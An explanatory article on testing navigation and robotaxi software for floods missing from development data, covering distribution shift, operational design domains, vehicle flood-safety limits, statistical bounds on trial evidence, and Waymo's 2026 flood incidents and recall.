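# Testing navigation AI for floods and extreme weather missing from its development data

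## Navigation systems and the conditions they were not developed for

A navigation system is software that does one or more of the following: perceive the road, estimate a vehicle's position and the road's condition, choose a route, or control the vehicle. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, depends on a system that does all of them. Ambulance dispatchers and officials planning an evacuation may use one that only chooses routes. Development data is everything developers use to train, tune and test a system before release. Most trials take place in benign conditions, meaning ordinary weather and passable roads.

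People then rely on the same systems in floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected flood water on a road in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. In *Safer This Way*, Panakkal, Wyderka and colleagues (2023) link 40 to 63% of flood deaths in developed countries to incidents on roads, and criticise work on intelligent transport for still concentrating on normal operating conditions.

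### From sensing to action, and where water gets in

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings, and perception software identifies features such as lanes and pedestrians in the recordings. Planning software predicts what may happen next and picks a course of action, which low-level controllers carry out. For floods, a finer division is more useful: perception, localisation (working out where the vehicle is), an estimate of the road's condition, route choice, vehicle control, and the fallback, which is what the system does when it cannot continue safely. Each stage mostly uses the output of earlier stages without checking it, so an early mistake can reach the vehicle's controls as a well-formed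 instruction.

Flooding affects perception first, because brown water covers lane markings and kerbs and its surface reflects the sky. Localisation often works by matching sensor data against a stored map, so it has less to match when the markings are under water. *FRED* (2026) contains recordings of the same roads flooded and dry, made at five places around Brisbane, Australia, so that developers could work on both problems.

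Even if the system recognises water, it still has to estimate what the water has done to the road, and people have much the same difficulty. Smith, Modra and colleagues (2017) point out in *Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows* that floodwater is often too murky to judge its depth, that the road underneath may have washed away, and that even trained observers struggle to estimate the speed of the flow without instruments.

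Route choice depends on the map being current. Official closure alerts usually cover only major highways, as Panakkal and colleagues note, and reports from drivers' apps can lag well behind the flooding and don't include measured depths. A planner may therefore still treat a street that flooded an hour ago as open. It can also treat a dry bridge as flooded if it uses a flood model directly, because these models typically calculate depth over bare ground, using terrain data with the bridges removed. When a bridge really is closed, the detour can be a problem. Hodge and colleagues mention a car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route is shut, which would be a poor choice during a flood.

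Floodwater makes a vehicle harder to control because its tyres lose grip. Smith and colleagues found that traction falls rapidly once water rises above the floor of the car, and that the rear wheels lose it far earlier than the front ones because they have no engine weighing them down. In such water, a controller tuned on dry or merely wet asphalt will command forces that the tyres cannot deliver.

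Stopping, the obvious fallback, is not always harmless. The water may be rising, and the stopped vehicle may block other traffic. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several robotaxis caused traffic jams in San Francisco when they could not get through flooded streets. A vehicle can turn back instead, but only while the road behind it is open.

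The right fix depends on which part of the system fails. In San Antonio, the system detected the water but made the wrong decision about what to do next, so more pictures of water in its development data might not have helped.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a system's development data and those in which it is used. Let x stand for the system's input, such as a camera image or a rainfall reading, and y for the correct answer or action. A flood brings a different joint pattern of x and y from the one in the development data. Hodge and colleagues sort shifts by which part of the pattern changes.

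In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct response to a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, rain on the lens and lower contrast can make a pedestrian on a crossing look unlike any in the training images, but the car should still brake.

In a concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but the correct response to them, p(y | x), changes. For example, a dark, shiny patch of water in the dip under a railway bridge might be a puddle after a shower, and the car should drive through it. After a cloudburst, a patch that looks identical on camera might be 60 cm deep, and the car should turn round. More photographs won't help the system distinguish the two cases, because the photographs look alike. It needs another input, such as a depth gauge reading or the rainfall total for the past hour.

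A label shift is a change in the mix of situations. Here p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays put, so flooded roads look the way flooded roads always did and there are simply far more of them. This sounds harmless, and it isn't. Take an invented detector that flags 90% of impassable roads and, by mistake, 1% of passable ones. If a share q of all roads is impassable, the chance that a flagged road really is impassable is

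0.9q / (0.9q + 0.01(1 − q)).

On an ordinary day, when one road in 10,000 is impassable, a flagged road has a less than 1% chance of being impassable, and a sensible developer would tune the planner to ignore a single flag. On a flood day, when one road in 20 is impassable, the chance is about 83%, so the same tuning is dangerous even though the detector is no better or worse. Using rainfall warnings to raise the planner's estimate of q, the share of roads that are impassable, would fix much of the problem without new training data.

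Real floods tend to combine all of these, which makes them hard to separate. Hodge and colleagues count the detour through the tunnel as a change that could alter the inputs, their correct labels, or both. They also say the gap in the data is hard to close partly because some data is too expensive or too dangerous to collect. For the *FRED* recordings, for example, researchers drove by hand as close to the water as they safely could, and crossed the flooded spots only months later, once they had dried out.

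### Outside the operational design domain, or inside it and untested

Developers specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which they intend a system to operate, known as its operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its wording from the engineering standard SAE J3016 and allows for limits on environment, geography, time of day and type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives as one example a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings. The draft UN rules on automated driving also emphasize defining the ODD, according to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. A UN forum approved the first global regulations in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

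If a robotaxi's operational design domain extends only to light rain, a flooded street is outside it, and nobody has shown that the car behaves safely there. Guidance from the University of York still asks developers to ensure that the vehicle detects when the stated conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver.

Suppose instead that the ODD includes heavy rain on fast roads, and that the development data contains many hours of heavy rain but no standing water. The same flood is now inside the ODD, so the developers have vouched for the car's behaviour there without evidence, and no weather limit will make it stop. Hodge and colleagues draw this as nested regions, in which the real world contains the ODD and the ODD contains the smaller area that the development data adequately covers. Their example is a traffic-sign reader built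 for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD but outside the area the data adequately covers. The second case is worse because the documentation doesn't show that the data is inadequate there.

Floods also fit badly into an ODD defined by weather. A river can cover a road hours after the rain has stopped, or after rain that fell elsewhere, so a rainfall limit can still allow a car to drive into deep water under a clear sky. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim response to San Antonio used map changes as well as weather-related controls to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooded fast roads from the system's approved scope of operation.

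### Which vehicles can cross which water

A flooded road's passability, meaning whether a given class of vehicle can cross it safely, depends on the vehicle as well as on the depth and speed of the water. Panakkal and colleagues warn that tools which do not account for vehicle class can misclassify roads and endanger emergency crews.

Shand, Cox and colleagues (2011), in *Appropriate Safety Criteria for Vehicles*, describe two ways in which a car loses its hold. In deep, slow water it floats, because the upward push exceeds its weight. In shallow, fast water it slides, because the sideways push exceeds the grip of its tyres. Buoyancy makes sliding easier as well, since a half-floating car presses less hard on the road. The Australian limits capture both effects with three conditions, all of which must hold for a crossing to count as safe, where d is the depth in metres and v the speed of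 the flow in metres per second:

d ≤ d_max,  v ≤ 3,  d × v ≤ s.

| | Small passenger car | Large four-wheel drive |
|---|---|---|
| Length | under 4.3 m | over 4.5 m |
| Weight | under 1,250 kg | over 2,000 kg |
| Ground clearance | under 12 cm | over 22 cm |
| Greatest depth in still water (d_max) | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Greatest depth × speed (s) | 0.3 m²/s | 0.6 m²/s |

A small car and a four-wheel drive may both cross still water 25 cm deep. If the water flows at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, its depth times its speed is 0.375 square metres per second, which is over the limit for the small car but within the limit for the four-wheel drive. A map that shows all flooded roads in one colour will therefore be wrong for one of them.

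Shand and colleagues offered these limits as draft values for stationary vehicles. They derived them largely from experiments of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and acknowledged that the values went beyond what the data could properly support. They had no adequate data on emergency vehicles. Smith and colleagues later put a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan Patrol in a tank, measured the force needed to move them with a winch at various water depths, and measured the force of flowing water on a 1:18 scale model. Both vehicles were more stable than the limits implied, but the team kept the limits because neither vehicle was the smallest in its class and laboratory conditions are less severe than those in a real flood. Azhar (2024) used a 1:14 scale model and computer simulation, and also found the Australian limits adequate when a light vehicle, a poor road surface and accelerating flow were combined.

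Other published figures differ from these. The Australian motoring organisation RACV passes on advice that a small car can float in as little as 15 cm of water and a large four-wheel drive in 45 cm. *Probabilistic functionality assessment of road networks for medical emergency vehicles during flooding* (He, Carhart and colleagues, 2026) uses floating depths of 45 cm for a car and 67 cm for an SUV, and treats ambulances as SUVs. Much of the difference comes from the purpose of each figure. Public advice has to protect the lightest car on the road, a floating depth is the depth at which a particular vehicle lifts off, and the Australian limits leave a margin below it. For an ambulance facing 55 cm of still water, a planner using the Australian limit for large four-wheel drives would close the road, while one using the SUV's floating depth would send the ambulance in.

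### An invented ambulance planner

Consider an invented route planner for a city's ambulances, with invented figures. It fails whenever it sends an ambulance to a road that the vehicle cannot cross. On dry days, which account for 95% of trips, it fails once in 10,000 trips. On flood days, which account for the other 5%, it fails once in 50. Let P(c) be the probability that a trip takes place in condition c, and F(c) the failure rate in that condition. The overall risk R is the sum over conditions:

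R = Σ P(c) × F(c)
= (0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.02)
= 0.000095 + 0.001
= 0.001095.

The overall failure rate is about 1.1 per 1,000 trips, and about 91% of failures occur on flood days. Halving the flood-day failure rate would therefore cut total failures by about 46%, compared with about 4% for halving the dry-day rate.

The overall risk depends on the weights as much as on the failure rates. If flood days came to account for 10% of trips, the risk would rise to about 2.1 failures per 1,000 with no change in the software, which is a city-wide label shift. "Flood day" is also a crude category, since it covers both an ankle-deep street and a burst river. He et al. use a finer sum of the same general form for roads in Bristol, England. They calculate how often a road would fail a given type of vehicle in each of ten floods, with return periods (the average interval between floods of at least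 that size) from 5 to 1,000 years, and weight each result by that flood's probability.

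## What a trial in good weather can prove

Suppose a city tries the invented ambulance planner on 3,000 dry trips, and it never picks a road that the ambulance cannot cross. Let p be the true chance of failure on a single trip. If the trips are independent and p is the same for each, the chance of seeing no failures in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The largest p that still leaves a clean record a 5% chance is the solution of

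(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the city can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that a planner with a failure rate above that bound would complete such a trial without a failure at most one time in 20.

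The bound holds only for the conditions the city sampled. All the trips were dry, so the planner could fail on every flood trip without contradicting the result. If 5% of trips are on flood days, the overall failure rate could be as high as (0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 1), or about 5.1%. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) contains a similar complaint about test mileage, which a developer can easily build up on empty roads where nothing challenges the car.

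If the city adds 20 flood trips, again without a failure, the exact upper bound on the failure rate in floods is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so the planner could still be failing on one flood trip in seven. A planner that fails on one flood trip in 50 has a 67% chance of completing 20 without a failure, and a 36% chance of completing 50. The city would need 149 flood trips without a failure to lower the bound to one in 50, and 2,995 to match its bound for dry days.

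Keeping the two conditions apart can also save work. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that separately estimates how often a triggering condition occurs and the chance of failure once it has occurred, then multiplies the two. For floods, a city could take the first number from decades of rainfall and road-closure records and use its trial to estimate the second. The chances of error add up, so multiplying two bounds that each have 97.5% confidence gives a bound with at least 95% confidence.

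### The chance of meeting a flood

A city cannot schedule flood trips. In any one year, the chance that an N-year flood stays away is 1 − 1/N. If years are independent, the chance that it stays away for T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, so the chance that a T-year trial includes at least one such flood is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^T.

| Length of trial | 10-year flood | 50-year flood | 100-year flood |
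|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 years | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 years | 41% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 years | 65% | 18% | 10% |

A two-year trial will therefore probably miss even the 10-year flood. To have a 95% chance of including one, the trial would have to last 29 years, and no developer will keep one version of the software running that long. The rule of three applies again here, since the same chance of including an N-year flood always requires a trial of about 3N years.

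Running the trial in several cities raises the chance of encountering a flood if the cities flood independently. Five cities over two years give ten city-years and a 65% chance of at least one 10-year flood. But neighbouring cities often share a storm, and a flood in one city tests the vehicles only on that city's roads.

The formula also assumes that the trial covers whole years. For a six-month trial, T = 0.5 gives a 5% chance of a 10-year flood. But if the river floods only in the wet season and all six months fall in the dry season, the true chance is close to zero, and ten more dry seasons would not raise it. A year-round trial can have the same gap if the operator parks its vehicles whenever a storm approaches. That's a sensible precaution, but it keeps the trips the city wants to know about out of the trial.

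### Two hundred trips in four storms

Suppose the city records 200 flood trips over four storms without a failure. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 1.5%. But trips in the same storm share conditions such as the blocked drains, the river level, the closure reports and the map version, so if the planner handles one trip well, it will probably handle the next one well too.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect. Let m be the number of trips in each storm, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two trips in the same storm, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. If a single outcome has variance σ², the total over one storm has variance

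mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²,

because each pair of trips adds a shared part. Independent trips would give only mσ². Dividing one by the other gives the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 trips per storm and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + (49 × 0.2) = 10.8. The 200 trips then carry about as much information as 200/10.8, or about 18, independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1.5% to roughly 15%. (The correction was built for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide for a trial with no failures.)

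Sending more ambulances into the same four storms barely helps. Even 2,000 trips would count as only about 20 independent trips, which is the ceiling for four storms at this ρ. If the city instead spread its 200 trips over 40 storms, they would count as about 111. Some researchers test flood models by withholding whole storms instead of randomly chosen hours for much the same reason.

The value of 0.2 for ρ is an assumption, and a trial without failures cannot test it, because correlation can't be measured when every outcome is the same. In the worst case, ρ = 1, all the trips in four storms count as only four trips, and the bound is 53%. If a city reports the number of storms as well as the number of trips, readers can at least calculate the bound for other values of ρ.

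The same assumption appears in the standards that developers use. ISO 21448, a standard for driver assistance and automated driving, contains an example in which a vehicle must cover a distance of −ln(α)/A without a failure. A is the highest acceptable failure rate per mile or kilometre, and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than that. With α at 5%, this is the rule of three. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the formula requires failures to be independent, failures to occur at a constant rate, and the test to cover the relevant situations. Flood driving is likely to break the first two conditions, and a dry trial breaks the third. A developer also cannot keep driving after a failure until the average looks better, because that gives a bad system extra chances to pass by luck.

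### Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. Writing for the research organisation RAND, they asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers in the United States, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They used

C = 1 − Rⁿ, or n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

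where C is the confidence, R is the chance of covering one mile without a failure, and n is the number of miles. For 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. The two researchers concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before release.

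Google's fleet had then covered about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so the lower figure no longer looks unrealistic. But those miles were not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo vehicle and falling in front of another car. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, and by their reasoning one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

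For more common crashes, the fleet has plenty of data. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is strong evidence about average driving in its cities, but floods are too small a share of that driving to affect the average much. Human mileage data is also too coarse for a fair comparison by driving condition. Waymo acknowledges that its human mileage figures are yearly averages, which don't capture differences by time of day, and that neither its own data nor the human data includes significant snow.

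Dividing the driving record into smaller parts soon leaves too little data in each. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports on a 2026 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that covered about 50 million driverless miles. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but in Austin it was 4% higher. The institute warned that the Austin sample was small and might not be a reliable guide, and a sample limited to flooded streets in Austin would be far smaller.

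Other researchers objected to Kalra and Paddock's framing of the problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) emphasises that these cars normally have built-in safety precautions and that their performance changes as the test miles add up. In December 2025, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues argued in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the question should be how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from the design. The researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence.

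The starting confidence is the weak point for floods because it has to come from evidence about floods. Earlier vehicles are an uncertain source of that evidence, since Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can alter a system's behaviour enough to make older evidence unrepresentative. This is also a reason not to pool a city's flood trips over many years.

### Testing rare conditions more often than they occur

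Kalra and Paddock called for new ways of demonstrating safety, and one of them, importance sampling, was already in use. Instead of waiting for rare conditions, testers deliberately produce too many of them, and then correct the result. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the procedure for crashes. Testers start with p(x), the natural frequency of each situation x, and choose a harsher mix, q(x). They draw N test cases from the harsher mix and record I(xᵢ) = 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimated natural crash rate is then

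(1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose 5% of the ambulance planner's real trips fall on flood days, but testers simulate 1,000 trips and set half of them on flood days. Each flood failure then has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each dry failure a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the planner fails on ten of the 500 flood trips and on no dry ones, the estimated failure rate is (10 × 0.1)/1,000, or 1 in 1,000. Had the testers kept the real 5% share, they would have expected about one failure in 1,000 trips, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

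*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) simulated human drivers cutting in front of an automated car and calculated that 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on real roads. A related approach searches for failures without estimating how common they are. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues ran a commercial truck planner through 2,000 ordinary simulations without a collision, while two targeted searches each found collisions within 300 runs.

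Importance sampling requires testers to know the natural frequencies and to sample every kind of situation in which failures are reasonably likely. If flood days really account for 10% of trips, the estimate above is too low by half. Poor coverage is harder to notice. Suppose the planner mostly fails on murky water of medium depth. If testers simulate only deep, obvious floods, the estimate misses those failures altogether. If they simulate murky, medium-depth water very rarely, a single failure there has a huge weight and can outweigh the other results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, describes the same problem, which can make an estimate collapse even when the tests produce plenty of failures.

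Testing on real roads is harder still, because testers cannot produce a storm on demand. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that applied importance sampling to a road trial. A route has so many features, including its geometry, traffic and weather, that nobody has a good way to choose the sampling distribution q.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can also learn from trips that nearly went wrong. Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics about the largest or smallest values in a set of data. Road-safety researchers often apply it to time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Near misses have short times, and a crash has a time of zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) explains that researchers fit a curve to the near misses and extend it to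 zero to estimate how often crashes will happen, without using crash records.

They can choose the near misses in two ways, which *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) compares. One is to take the worst value from each fixed period, such as every ten minutes. The other is to take every value beyond a threshold u. In the threshold method, the chance that a value X exceeds some larger value x, given that it exceeds u, is

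(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), and a larger ξ means that extreme values are more common.

In an invented trial, the planner sends ambulances through shallow water. On 2% of trips the water is deeper than 10 cm, but it never reaches 50 cm, the Australian still-water limit for a large four-wheel drive. With σ = 8 cm and ξ = 0, the estimated chance of sending an ambulance into more than 50 cm of water is 0.02 × e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 7,400 trips. With ξ = 0.2, it is 0.02 × 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 1,600. Both curves might fit a few dozen puddles about equally well.

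The method has done well on ordinary roads. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which estimated collision rates agreed with traffic statistics after much less driving than the rule of three would require. The results depended heavily, however, on which measure of closeness the researchers chose. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews newer work that uses recordings from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk in real time on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

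The extrapolation assumes that the same process produces both the near misses and the failures. That is reasonable for two cars that keep braking a little late, but doubtful for floods. Puddles come from rain and slow drains, while a river that bursts its bank can put a metre of water on the same road within minutes. A trial in dry weather also provides no water depths to extrapolate from.

### When past floods are a poor guide

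Return periods come from past records, and the climate that produced those records is changing. Warmer air can hold more moisture and release it in heavier downpours. A flood that engineers class as a 50-year event from old records may now come every 20 years on average, while some floods elsewhere may have become rarer. New paving and drains can also change how often floods happen. This problem affects the natural frequencies used in importance sampling as much as the table of trial lengths.

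One reply is that the arithmetic still works if the yearly chance changes. If the chance of a flood is p₁ in the first year, p₂ in the second and so on, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T).

If the 50-year flood has become a 20-year flood, a two-year trial has a 10% chance of including one instead of 4%. The trial will still probably miss it, so even a large error in the return period doesn't justify relying on short trials. The error matters much more after release, because the chance of encountering that flood over ten years of service rises from 18% to 40%.

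This reply requires estimates of p₁, p₂ and the rest, which are hard to make. Large floods are rare, so a few decades of records may not be enough to tell a real trend from a run of wet years, and using a badly estimated trend could be worse than using none. A city can try several plausible return periods and see whether its decision changes.

The city can also assess a flood's effects separately from its frequency, as He and colleagues did for Bristol's roads. A planner that sends an ambulance into 60 cm of water makes the same mistake whether floods that deep come every 50 years or every 20. If the city records its test results by water depth and flow speed, it can reweight them as the climate changes without repeating the tests, as long as new floods stay within the range of depths and speeds it tested.

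## Robotaxis in floods in 2026

Most of the public evidence on how driverless cars behave in real floods comes from one company, Waymo. By the spring of 2026, it was carrying passengers in 11 US cities and making more than half a million trips a week. Waymos carrying passengers had already got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm in September 2025, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. No passengers were injured, and Waymo suspended service there for three days after the September storm.

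### Two incidents in San Antonio

Waymo opened a limited service in San Antonio in February 2026 with a few dozen cars. On 4 April, one of them got into high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, and a crew had to pull it out. The car was empty, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

Much heavier rain followed on 20 April. According to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, the airport recorded 4.42 inches (11 cm) that day, its third-highest daily total for April on record, and two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area. That night another empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water carried it into Salado Creek, and Waymo retrieved it four days later.

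Waymo has described this incident in several ways. It first said, in KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026), that the car had entered a flooded road during intense rain and that a flow of water had pulled it in. About a week later, a spokesman described the car as "caught in the rising waters", which suggests that the flood had overtaken it. Waymo then gave a more specific and less flattering account in its recall report to NHTSA, stating that the car had detected potentially untraversable water and continued at reduced speed.

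### Recall 26E026

US manufacturers must report any safety defects they find to NHTSA. Waymo reported that, on higher-speed roads, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that may be impossible to cross. The report covers 3,791 automated driving systems, one for every vehicle in Waymo's fleet that could drive without a human, and lists all of them as having the defect.

On 20 April, after the car had gone into the water, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooded fast roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. The report's chronology lists these steps but omits the 4 April incident, so it does not show whether the same defect caused that incident.

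Waymo's recall was for software, and because Waymo owns every car, it could update them all at once. Electrek (2026) compared this to a bug fix and pointed out that no customer's car would go months without the fix. The word "recall" still caused some confusion. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that Waymo withdrew all 3,791 vehicles nationwide after a later incident in Atlanta, but AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported at the time that service in other markets was running normally.

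In May, however, Waymo had no finished fix. On 11 May NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied", the agency told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy.

Waymo also left the cause-of-defect field blank. It gave more detail about a later recall, for cars that entered freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes software that recognises those zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. From this, an outside engineer can infer that both perception and planning needed work. For floods, the public has only the one-sentence description and the brief account of 20 April.

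### What went wrong after the car detected the water

Electrek argued that two incidents in about two weeks suggested the flood detection needed significant improvement. But by Waymo's account, detection worked at least partly on 20 April. The two main possibilities are that the system underestimated the water's depth or speed, or that it recognised the danger but the planner did not stop the car. A lack of braking distance is less likely, because the car had time to slow down and Waymo describes a failure to stop but does not mention late detection.

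The limitation to higher-speed roads is a clue. Stopping has a cost too, especially where other drivers are approaching fast from behind. Let p be the chance that the water is impassable, L the loss from driving into impassable water, and B the loss from stopping. Driving on has an expected loss of pL, so a planner that minimises expected loss will stop only when

p > B / L.

In an invented example, L is 1,000 and B is 10 on a quiet street, so the car should stop once p exceeds 1%. On a 40 mph road, the risk of a rear-end crash might raise B to 100 and the threshold to 10%. Water with a 5% chance of being impassable would then stop the car on the quiet street but not on the fast road. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its planner makes such a trade-off, but one that did would have the defect in the recall report if the values of B and L were badly chosen or the estimate of p was too low. Slowing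 down is reasonable in such a scheme because it gives the sensors more time, but only if the car then stops when the doubt remains.

Two news outlets have offered explanations for why Waymo's cars drove into floods. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggested, based on a Reddit video, that Waymo had overcorrected after earlier versions stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* says the decision software had no condition that forced a stop for water. That fits what happened, but so does a stopping rule with too high a threshold, and Waymo has confirmed neither.

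The public record also doesn't show that floods were missing from the development data. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, thought Waymo would need more data on such situations, probably from a lot of driving or supervised manual driving (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). He may well be right. A developer can have thousands of labelled pictures of water but very few recordings of what a car should do on reaching it, in which case detection would work and planning would fail. But a developer with plenty of flood data could produce the same failure by setting the planner's penalties wrongly. Telling the two apart would require Waymo's training records, or at least an entry in that blank field.

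### Why the restrictions did not prevent Atlanta

The weather controls and map changes in Waymo's interim remedy limited when and where the cars could drive, but didn't change what a car did once it reached the water. In the earlier sum for an ambulance planner, R = Σ P(c) × F(c), the restrictions lower P, the share of trips that meet a flooded fast road, and leave F, the failure rate on those trips, unchanged. They are a sensible stopgap, since avoiding 90% of these encounters would prevent about 90% of the failures, but the remaining 10% would be as dangerous as before.

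On 20 May, a downpour and clogged drains flooded streets across Atlanta. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo entered a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour before the company recovered it. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which could also describe a car waiting safely at the edge. Videos of the storm showed at least one Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights.

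Waymo said the storm had been too quick, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's other internal triggers had taken effect. A weather control protects cars only if it takes effect early enough for the operator to get them off a road before the road floods.

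The Next Web concluded that the software patch had failed and that Waymo's weather monitoring had no signal to act on. Some of this is inaccurate. The article dates the patch to less than two weeks before the Atlanta incident, but the restrictions had been in place for a month, and Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts were "just one of the inputs" to its monitoring. But if Waymo had other inputs, they were also too slow. Waymo could respond sooner by acting on lighter rain or a less certain forecast, but it would then suspend service on more days when no road floods.

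Waymo had acted on official alerts before. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reported that the company suspended service in the city on Christmas Day 2025 and told customers the reason was a flash flood warning. The San Antonio case is harder to interpret because there were warnings on 20 April, but FOX Weather does not give their times. If they came before the car reached the water, Waymo's rules at the time let the car drive there despite a signal that the company had lacked in Atlanta.

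Some floods cannot be predicted from the weather. The Atlanta newspaper asked how a Waymo would respond to water from a burst main, and Waymo did not answer. High tides can also flood coastal streets on a dry day. Map changes help somewhat with places that flood repeatedly, because cities often know where those are. San Antonio's fire department lists the crossings where it rescues the most motorists, and the worst, Old Seguin Road at Salado Creek, had 46 rescues from 2015 to 2025, according to the City of San Antonio's *Flood Awareness Week*. A street that floods because leaves have blocked its drains may not be on any such list.

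### One passenger's trip through Atlanta

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in another Waymo during the same storm. Her commute, which usually takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. Her account is useful because each stop points to a different part of the system.

The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety, a standard fallback, and took its passenger into a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt and got out on its own after five to ten minutes. The car in San Antonio, by contrast, had slowed first. Knudsen's impression was that the car near Morehouse could not sense the water ahead. That would explain its normal speed, but it is also possible that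 the system detected the water and classified it as a puddle.

The last stop was under a bridge, where the right lane held more water than the left. Cars in the left lane were getting through fairly easily, but the Waymo took the right lane and got stuck, and an agent again had to reverse it. A human driver would probably have followed the cars that were getting through. Seeing other vehicles cross is evidence that the water is shallow enough, but it can mislead, because a pickup truck can cross water that would float a small car.

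Waymo replied that only one vehicle in Atlanta had needed recovery and that the storm had temporarily held up "a handful" of others. Knudsen's car entered floodwater three times in one trip with a passenger aboard, but it eventually continued without a tow, so it is not the one vehicle in Waymo's recovery count.

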